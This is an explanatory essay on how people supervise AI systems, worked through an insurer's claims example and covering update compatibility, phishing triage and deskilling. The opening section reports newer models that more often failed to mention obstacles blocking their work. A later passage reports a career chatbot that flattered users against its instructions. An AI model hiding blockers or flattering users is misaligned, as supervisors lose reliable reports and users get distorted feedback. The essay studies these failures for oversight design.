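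Honesty about obstacles is easier to test, because a tester can plant an obstacle and see whether the model reports it. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of two new models, reports that they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception", although an accidental omission misleads a supervisor just as badly.

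For the insurer, such an omission can be worse than an ordinary error. Suppose the agent can't open a document for 50 of the 1,000 claims, so it guesses and gets 20 of those claims wrong. If it reports the problem, the reviewer can find all 20 errors by checking 50 files. Otherwise, the reviewer has to look for them among 1,000 letters that look equally complete.

OpenAI's result also shows that a newer model can be better in most respects but worse in one that its supervisor depends on, and that wording can help. An insurer can test the effect of wording by removing a document from some old claims and reading what the agent writes.

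Harari found, in 17,930 turns of conversation, that the career chatbot followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies, but neglected vaguer ones. It was told not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never gently challenged them. The chatbot used GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may do better. Still, "for every choice the policy leaves open, name the option you rejected and one reason for it" is a safer instruction than "be balanced", because a reviewer can see at a glance whether the agent has obeyed it.

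### Approving plans and steps

Approving the agent's plan lets the supervisor correct a misunderstanding with little effort, especially if the interface asks about the plan's assumptions, as in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. But the agent writes the plan before it has seen everything in the file. It may discover only halfway through a claim that the damaged cupboards are no longer sold, and the plan won't cover the choice that follows.

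Reading the record of what the agent did has a different weakness, because people may accept a wrong result when the process seems reasonable. This was the most common reason people gave for accepting wrong results in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), where they checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. Some were also reassured just because there was supporting evidence. Participants wanted the display to show paths the agent had not taken, and to distinguish information the agent could not find from information that contradicted its answer.

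Watching the agent live is no easier. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users, 10 of whom often watched their agents to catch mistakes. One stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder, but they mostly found the running record hard to follow. Eleven of the 12 switched to other work while they waited.

Supervisors also have too much to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce.

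The remaining option is for the agent to stop and ask before each step. If it takes 20 steps per claim, 1,000 claims produce 20,000 requests, which take the reviewer about 28 hours at five seconds each. If 40 of the steps are wrong, the reviewer should approve 99.8% of the requests. The reviewer will probably soon approve them without reading, much as people ignore an alarm that keeps going off for nothing, and the insurer will have a record showing that a person authorised all 40 mistakes.

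That is an inference from research on alarms, since none of the experiments on agents described here varied how often the agent asked. Pu and colleagues did find that suggestions added to people's mental load when they came too often or looked too many steps ahead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue for showing alternatives after the work is finished, partly because constant questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but they did not compare this with asking questions during the work.

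If the agent asked only before sending a letter or a payment, it would make about 1,000 requests, and the same 28 hours would allow 100 seconds for each. A misread invoice doesn't need its own request, because the reviewer can still correct it before the letter goes out. The insurer can also make some steps reversible, for instance by holding every refusal for a day.

People seem more reluctant to let an AI act for them than to consult it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a choice of three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. For new tasks, people rejected all three 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, and reluctance to hand over an action doesn't show that people check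 it well when asked to approve it.

### A phishing agent with large gains

Sometimes it is best for the supervisor to see much less of the work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) evaluates an agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Most of these emails are harmless, and security analysts spend much of their time confirming that. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent and ran the trial.

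The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it flagged as malicious at the top. The third saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent was involved. Because the agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, Bono added mistakes by giving some emails a false verdict with a plausible reason.

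In normal use, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts never see them. The analysts in the trial judged all 25 emails, so Bono combined their verdicts on the flagged emails with the agent's on the rest. By this calculation, and assuming the agent makes no mistakes, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. If threats make up 20% of the emails, and the agent misses a fifth of them and is wrong about a fifth of the emails it flags, the gain is about threefold. In both cases, 83% of the gain came from not showing analysts the cleared emails, and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

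The analysts' verdicts on all the emails show what the agent did to their judgment.

| Email | Correct without the agent | Correct when analysts saw its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Threat that the agent flagged | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless email that the agent cleared | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless email that the agent wrongly flagged | 52% | 46% |
| Threat that the agent wrongly cleared | 83% | 54% |

The differences in the first and third rows could be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that analysts automatically accepted the agent's warnings. But they did accept its "not malicious" verdicts, and missed 46% of the threats it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. They had some reason to be less careful, because Bono had told them that 95% of these verdicts were correct.

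Bono concludes that having analysts read the cleared emails has little benefit, since they mostly agree with the agent. That seems too strong. If the agent that makes mistakes screens 1,000 emails, 200 of them threats, it clears 800, including 40 threats. If nobody reads the cleared emails, all 40 threats get through. Analysts who read them with the agent's verdict beside each would catch about 22 of the 40, and would also wrongly flag about 106 harmless emails. At the trial's average of 50 seconds per email, this would take 11 hours, or half an hour per threat caught. That is very little time for stopping an email that would let an attacker into the company's network, though it is a lot for a crude lottery scam.

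Without seeing the agent's verdicts, the same analysts would catch about 33 of the 40 threats but wrongly flag about 266 harmless emails. Hiding the verdicts would therefore make sense for a random check of cleared emails, like the one suggested earlier for claims that the system settles alone.

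## How do people learn where the system fails, and what happens after an update?

Reviewers can't check every answer from a system that handles hundreds of cases, so they have to choose which ones to check. They choose based on their mental model, which is their idea of where the system succeeds and fails. Reviewers can build this model from experience, or an insurer can try to teach it to them, but an update to the system can suddenly make it wrong.

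### How a mental model of errors forms

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims come with handwritten invoices, and the claims system gets 120 of those wrong but only 30 of the other 800. A reviewer who knows this can decide the 200 alone, getting 160 right at the reviewer's usual rate of 80%, and follow the system on the rest, where it gets 770 right. That gives 930 correct decisions. If the same 150 errors were spread evenly over every kind of claim, no such rule would help, and following the system throughout would give 850 correct decisions.

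In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to study how people find patterns in an AI's failures. Players on an assembly line decide whether each object is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer, and the player either accepts it or presses a button that always gives the right one. Accepting earns four cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, while the button earns nothing. Because the right answers are random, players can't learn to spot defects themselves, so they can make money only by learning when Marvin fails.

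For one player, Marvin failed on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the player started overriding Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers about small blue ones. The player lost more money before working out that colour didn't matter. People can also generalise too far, for example by distrusting Marvin on all small objects. Similarly, a reviewer who catches the system misreading a plumber's handwritten invoice for a burst pipe can't yet tell whether the cause is the plumber, the burst pipe or the handwriting, and can only find out from further errors.

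Players earned more when one combination of features (say, red squares) described Marvin's errors than when two did (red squares and small circles). They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible patterns to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. Players still improved with practice in groups where Marvin was wrong on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern, but never wrong on the others. In another group, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

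The payments may explain part of that failure. When Marvin was wrong on 15% of the objects outside the pattern, accepting its answer there earned an average of one cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of four. Some players may have understood the pattern and pressed the button anyway. Each group also had only 25 players. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, which probably makes learning look easier than it is. There is little other evidence to compare with these results, since *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of error.

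Most real errors probably follow a pattern like the one players failed to learn. The claims system gets 60% of the handwritten claims wrong, but also about 4% of the others. The reviewer also learns of errors late, if at all, while players saw the result of every choice immediately. An insurer shouldn't expect its reviewers to work out the pattern without help.

Someone who knows the pattern in a system's errors can sometimes prevent them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a war game with AIs that had planted faults. One AI stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to draw the enemies elsewhere. Similarly, a reviewer could ask the garage for a typed invoice before running the claim.

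The paper also suggests that people may do better with a simpler, more consistent AI, even if it is less capable. In the claims example, a system might get only 840 of the 1,000 claims right but make all 160 of its errors on handwritten ones. A reviewer who knew this could decide the handwritten claims without the system, getting 160 right, and accept its correct answers on the other 800, for a total of 960.

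### Teaching people where the system fails

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach people where an AI fails before they began working with it. Crowdworkers answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI, which was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. One group of 50 first worked through nine examples chosen by an algorithm. After answering each one, they learned whether they and the AI were right, saw two contrasting examples and wrote down a rule. Their rules stayed on the screen during a 15-question test.

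Only 25 of the 50 people wrote down the right lesson, that the AI was good or bad at a particular topic. They scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test, and the other 25 scored 53.5. The score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The lesson may not have caused the whole difference, because attentive people would probably be better at both finding the lesson and answering the test questions.

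The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, almost the same as an untaught group's 57.6. The taught group was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Even people who had learned the right lesson often failed to follow it.

Software might put the rule into words for learners who can't. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group in plain language. The program then finds cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the model rewrites it. One description of road photographs changed from highways at night to uncongested highways at night after the program found a similar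 photograph of a busy city street outside the group.

People learned these rules in short lessons. In each lesson, they judged a case, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule for cases of that kind. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The researchers tested this on two tasks, looking for traffic lights in blurred road photographs and answering exam questions, with about 50 people in each group.

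| Help | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (person alone) | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI's answers | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| AI's answers, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| AI's answers with advice on when to use them | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| AI's answers with that advice, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points and made people faster, but didn't help with the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons didn't help there because the AI was much better than people at the exam and its explanations often expressed uncertainty. The other differences between people who had the AI's answers could be due to chance, including the apparent harm from giving advice without lessons. People given a shorter form of training, without the written rules, reached 80.4% accuracy on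 traffic lights, so the rules may have contributed less than the table suggests.

Everyone in these groups, whether or not they were taught, had also read a short card about the AI. The traffic light card gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of photograph, such as 90% on those with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four. The experiment therefore measured what the lessons added for people who had already read a card. An insurer that has already counted its system's errors could write such a card in an afternoon, and should probably do so before developing lessons.

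Lessons about where the system fails don't stay useful forever. People may stop needing them with practice, as Google DeepMind's fact-checkers seemed to stop needing the help they were given, and a new version of the system can make a lesson false.

### How a better system can make the pair worse

Suppliers have good reasons to update their AI systems. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes how a system can become less accurate when its cases stop resembling the data it was trained on. This can happen when a hospital changes its records software, or when news of a celebrity's rare illness brings in many more people who fear they have it.

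Retraining on newer data can restore accuracy, but it can also change answers that were correct. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed the system. The doctor can't just prefer the second diagnosis, because a newer version isn't always right.

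Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure how far an update preserves what users could previously count on:

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Suppose a new version of the claims system gets 900 claims right instead of 850. It fixes 110 old errors but gets 60 claims wrong that the old version got right, so its compatibility is 790 ÷ 850, or 93%. That is only slightly higher than the score of about 90% it would get if its errors were unrelated to the old version's. The lowest possible score for any version that gets 900 right is 88% (750 ÷ 850).

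In this example, all 60 new errors are on claims for storm damage.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Reviewer alone | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten invoice | 200 | 160 | 80 | 190 |
| Storm damage, typed invoice | 150 | 120 | 140 | 80 |
| All others | 650 | 520 | 630 | 630 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 850 | 900 |

The reviewer has learned to decide handwritten claims alone and to accept the system's other answers without much checking. This habit gave 930 correct decisions with the old version, but it gives 870 (160 + 80 + 630) with the new one. The reviewer and system together therefore get 60 fewer claims right after the update, even though the system alone gets 50 more right.

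After an update, new errors tend to occur on claims the reviewer has stopped checking. An error is new only if the old version got that claim right, and those are the claims on which the reviewer has learned to trust the system. A colleague who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would have made 50 more correct decisions after the update, so the update harms the person with the better mental model.

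Bansal and colleagues showed this in the assembly-line game. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so Marvin failed only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players did better than players who had no update. For other players, the update introduced new errors, and they did worse than players who kept the less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern.

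Ordinary retraining doesn't prevent such losses. The researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every new version performed better overall, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. A commercial system would start from far more than 200 examples, so its updates should usually be less disruptive.

### Training the new version to keep old right answers

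A developer can discourage new errors during retraining. Training normally works by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the system gives less probability to the right answers. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases that the old version got right

The developer chooses λ (lambda). If it is 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice.

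Suppose the supplier could release either the version above, with 60 new errors and 40 old ones, or a version that gets 880 claims right, with 10 new errors and 110 old ones. If each error adds one unit of loss, as in ordinary training, the first version has the lower loss, 100 against 120. With λ at 1, new errors count twice, so the totals become 160 and 130 and the second version has the lower loss. In the researchers' tests, developers could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but further increases reduced accuracy more.

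The penalty applies only where the old version was right, so it doesn't preserve the old version's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues also tried making the new version imitate the old one entirely, including its mistakes, and this worked less well. But the 880 version does leave 20 more errors in the system's answers, so it is partly fair to object that the penalty protects old habits at the expense of better answers.

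Whether those 20 errors are worth accepting depends on how fast the reviewer learns. Suppose the 880 version fixes 40 errors on handwritten claims and makes its 10 new errors on storm claims. A reviewer with the old habit gets 920 claims right from the first day. With the 900 version, the same reviewer starts at 870 but can reach 940 after learning to trust the system on handwritten claims and decide storm claims without it.

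If that takes 1,000 claims, the insurer loses 50 correct decisions and needs another 2,500 claims to recover them. The supplier may release its next update before then. But if somebody tells the reviewer about storm claims on the first day, the reviewer and the system could get 940 right almost immediately, and the insurer would have no reason to prefer the less accurate version.

The penalty is therefore most useful when nobody can explain the change to users. Bansal and colleagues expect this to be common, because developers may update often, experts have little time for retraining, and many changes can't be summarized in a way people could understand. Where the system settles claims without a reviewer, there are no habits to protect, so the insurer should only want fewer and less harmful errors.

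Even with a reviewer, the penalty protects more right answers than it needs to. This reviewer ignores the system on handwritten claims, so losing right answers there would do no harm. A supplier with many customers can't track which answers each user trusts, so it has to protect every right answer and may give up accuracy that some users would prefer.

### Can people tell whether an update has helped?

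Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people and a game in which a software agent collects coloured balls and avoids lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The program then chose a new version from a set of ready-made ones, picking whichever agreed best with the corrections so far. It warned participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. What they saw next depended on their group:

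- 69 people read a notice that the agent had been updated, and the new version took over automatically.
- 62 people saw the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- 76 people saw both versions on a randomly chosen board.
- 73 people saw both versions on the board where their scores differed most.

The last three groups could accept or reject the new version. Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it picked the version with the better average score on 18 boards. When the update had not improved the agent, people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The group that saw the biggest difference also made the most correct choices overall.

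The familiar board misled people because an update that improves the agent there can still fail on other boards. In the group with automatic updates, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board that the participant had corrected, but only 65% improved it on average across boards. An insurer would make the same mistake if it complained about one badly handled flood claim and then judged the updated system by rerunning only that claim.

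People were about equally satisfied with all the demonstrations, and they thought the familiar board showed the effect of their corrections better than the board with the biggest difference. But those who saw the biggest difference got better agents, averaging 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for those who saw random boards and 8.11 for those who only read a notice. The comparison with the notice is a little unfair, because that group could not reject a bad update.

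The insurer could do the equivalent by showing reviewers the claims on which the two versions disagree. Each claim has only two possible answers, so one version must be right whenever they differ. The example has 170 such claims, 110 that the update fixed and 60 that it broke. A random sample of 40 would include about 26 fixes and 14 new errors. The sample should be random because showing only the most striking changes could make a good update look bad. Somebody also has to work out the right answers, which the researchers' game supplied automatically.

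Reviewers may judge an update by how its explanations sound. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) asked people to decide, with an AI's help, whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would fail to repay loans. Halfway through, the AI's explanations changed by different amounts for different groups, while every group got the same recommendations. People noticed the changes, but the study found no reliable sign that the changes affected how often they followed the AI.

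Their opinions did change in the loan task, where they had some knowledge. Their trust and satisfaction rose or fell with how well the new explanations matched what they already believed, partly because they thought the AI's accuracy had changed. A claims reviewer who says the latest version is much better may therefore be responding only to reasons that better match their own beliefs.

### What an update notice should contain

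Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, an opinion paper on medical AI, argues that clinicians need to know when a system's recommendations shift, how often it changes and what data is behind the changes. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't tell a reviewer which claims to check on Monday morning. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose giving users something more practical, details of how the AI performs on particular groups of cases. An update notice could do this for both versions. For the claims system, it might read:

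> A new version of the system starts on 1 March. It gets 90% of our test claims right, up from 85%. Its accuracy on storm damage claims fell from 93% to 53%, so you need to decide those yourself before looking at its answer. Its accuracy on handwritten invoices rose from 40% to 95%, so you no longer need to decide those alone. We have attached 40 claims on which the two versions disagree, with the correct answers.

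The notice puts the new weakness before the improvement because that is where the old habit now does harm. It also cancels the old advice about handwriting, because otherwise a careful reviewer would keep deciding those claims alone and get 160 right instead of 190. The percentages come from 150 storm claims and 200 handwritten ones, which is enough to justify the advice. If the test had included only ten storm claims, the insurer should have said in the notice that it didn't yet know how the new version handles them.

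None of the experiments described here tested a notice like this on people at work, and their updates changed a classifier, a game agent or a set of explanations. An update to a language model can also change behavior that a table of right and wrong answers leaves out. For example, OpenAI's November 2026 models more often failed to mention obstacles in two tests. The notice for an agent that writes letters should therefore also cover changes in behavior, such as whether the agent still reports that it couldn't open a document.

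Some systems retrain continuously, so there is no obvious day to send reviewers a notice. Copies in two offices can also start to give different answers if each learns from local claims, and a reviewer who changes office may then need a notice even though neither office has announced an update. The insurer could ask the supplier for numbered versions on fixed dates. If the supplier refuses, the insurer can run the same set of old claims through each copy every week and write to its reviewers when the answers change.

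## Does the person keep the skill to judge?

Under the notice about the new version, the reviewer decides storm damage claims alone. With the old version, the reviewer had accepted the system's answers on those claims with little checking, perhaps for a year. If the reviewer can still get 80% of them right, the total is 940 correct decisions, as calculated earlier. If a year without practice has lowered that to 60%, the reviewer gets 90 of the 150 storm claims right instead of 120, and the total falls to 910.

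The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who must also watch the machine and step in when it fails. The remaining tasks tend to be the hardest, but the operator no longer does the routine work that kept their skills in practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training when a system is automated.

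People who only monitor an automated process can struggle to take over when it fails, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. They may have lost the skill or stopped following what is going on, and these causes need different treatment. A supervisor who takes over a half-finished flood claim from an agent may not know what the agent has done so far. A good summary can fix that in minutes, but it won't help much if the supervisor has forgotten how to interpret a flood exclusion.

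### Evidence from experienced doctors

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study.

That study was Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors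 had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the centres had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred. They also had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, so they couldn't rule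 out that busier doctors spent less time looking.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. This objection seems weaker. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, by about the same proportion as the main result, and advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a large change.

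The results with AI switched on are harder to explain. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the centres had AI. This difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection, so the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that those trials may favour AI partly because doctors who are used to it do worse without it.

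If the doctors did get worse, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. They still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. A lapse of attention could appear within weeks and might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

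A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies on matched patients. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced got better at finding them without it. Those who had started below 25% neither improved nor got worse. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

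The longer follow-up makes this study somewhat more convincing about lasting skill, but it too was observational. Neither study tested the situation that worried Bainbridge, because the doctors in both still worked without AI much of the time. A reviewer who never decides a storm claim without AI gets less practice than those doctors did.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

An experienced reviewer can lose a skill, but a trainee who has used the system since the first day may never acquire it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that a lost skill is easier to notice and repair than one never acquired. Earlier assessments show what the person could do, and the remedy is to resume the practice.

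A trainee has no earlier record, and good results with the system can hide a lack of skill. With the old version, a trainee who accepts every answer gets 850 claims right in the first week, while the experienced reviewer gets 800 right working alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that people's results on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they later did without it.

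Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and the surgeon Joseph Sakran describe how AI might keep trainee doctors from learning to reason, in an article summarised by 凤凰网. Trainees used to struggle to list a patient's possible diagnoses and learn from the ones they missed. Now they can ask a medical chatbot for a nearly complete list. Bajaj and Sakran argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may recover the ability, but one who never learned may not. In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard finds AI very useful in her own work but has the same worry about her students.

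The evidence on learning new skills is stronger than the evidence on losing existing ones, because researchers studying learning can randomly decide who gets AI. In a 2026 trial published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The assistant group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

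The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

Programmers who left the coding to the AI, or relied on it to fix their errors, averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so differences in ability may explain some of the gap. They also took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later.

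Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the trial took place in about fifty mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school. One group practised with an ordinary version, another with a version designed to give hints instead of solutions, and a third without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

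| Group | Practice results, compared with no AI | Exam results, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the students who got them learned no more than those who had practised alone, even though they did more than twice as well in practice. If an insurer judged its training by how well trainees do while using the system, it would count both kinds of chatbot as a success.

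Even a few minutes of AI help can make people do worse without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5, and then removed the help without warning. In the larger of two experiments with fractions, people who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, while the others solved 77%. The first experiment found a gap of 17 percentage points, but it screened out weak participants less effectively in the AI group, because the AI had solved problems for them.

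Adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes, but those who had used AI had practised less, and Liu and colleagues think they also gave up more easily because they had come to expect immediate answers. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped 13% of the last problems, compared with 7% for people who never had AI. Correct answers earned nothing extra, so people had little reason to persist. A claims reviewer has more reason to try, but this result and the Polish one suggest that a drop in performance without AI can come from reduced effort as well as lost skill.

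### Do the effects last?

Researchers usually measure learning by testing people again after a delay, without help. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews two such experiments, which had opposite results. In Barcaui's experiment with 120 people, those who had used a chatbot freely while studying scored 11 percentage points lower after 45 days than those who had studied in the traditional way. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores among 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

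The way people used the assistant may explain some of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, people who asked the assistant for explanations made most of the gains, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. The participants again chose how to use the assistant, so the experiment doesn't prove that their choice caused the difference. Fan concludes that no existing evidence shows whether AI is eroding or improving skills across the population.

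### Four remedies

An insurer has several ways to keep its reviewers in practice. The table applies four of them to storm claims.

| Remedy | What the reviewer does | What researchers have measured | Retention tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided cases | Decides some storm claims with the system off | Detection rates of doctors who kept some unaided work | Followed for up to three years, but not in a randomised trial |
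| Hints instead of answers | Sees the relevant clause but no recommendation | Unaided exam results after practice | No |
| Deciding first | Records a decision before seeing the system's | Mostly decisions made with AI in a single session | No |
| Feedback on own errors | Learns which decisions were wrong, and why | Improvement in a skill that people practised themselves | Not established |

The most direct answer to Bainbridge's problem is to have people regularly handle cases without the AI. Bajaj and Sakran propose this for medical trainees, much as the American aviation regulator advises pilots to regularly switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. But the doctors in both colonoscopy studies already had plenty of unaided cases, and only one study found that their skills held up. Unaided work may therefore be necessary but not enough.

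The choice of practice cases also matters, because deferral gives the reviewer practice only on claims where the system is unsure, while skill is most likely to fade on the kinds of claim the system handles confidently. A random 50 of the 1,000 claims would include only seven or eight about storms, so an insurer that needs the reviewer's judgment on storms should deliberately include more of them. At ten minutes each, 50 practice claims take a little over eight hours. The practice need not cause extra wrong decisions, because the reviewer can look at the system's answer before the insurer settles the claim.

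For trainees, hints have the best evidence, because Bastani and colleagues assigned them at random and then tested students without AI. For an experienced reviewer who already knows the policy, hints may only slow the work down.

Deciding first is a form of cognitive forcing, which can reduce overreliance, and it makes the reviewer practise on every claim. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mainly tested such steps within single sessions. Someone who reflects only when the software prompts them may lose the habit of doing so on their own and come to depend on the prompt.

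AI feedback on work that people do themselves is promising. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. The feedback has to be specific, at least for beginners. In a semester-long trial with 329 students by Alsaiari and colleagues, the odds that students would revise their work were about three times as high with feedback on what to change as with feedback that only prompted them to reflect. More revision doesn't necessarily mean that the students became better writers.

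Comparing a first decision with the system's answer does not give the reviewer good enough feedback, because the new version gets 70 of the 150 storm claims wrong. A reviewer who treated its answers as correct would learn its mistakes, so a senior colleague should check at least some of the practice claims. No trial described here shows which remedy preserves skill at work for a year, so it is probably most sensible to combine unaided decisions with feedback from a colleague and test the reviewer's unaided accuracy every few months.

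### Skills that may be allowed to fade

Keeping every skill would waste time, and some skills stop being useful. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery didn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology had improved so much that they no longer needed to. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Lenharo, hopes people will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to hand over to AI.

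This is reasonable only if nobody has to fall back on the skill when the system fails. Chehade's example met that condition only once surgeons could deal with complications by other means. Until then, a patient with a serious complication might still have needed someone who could operate the old way.

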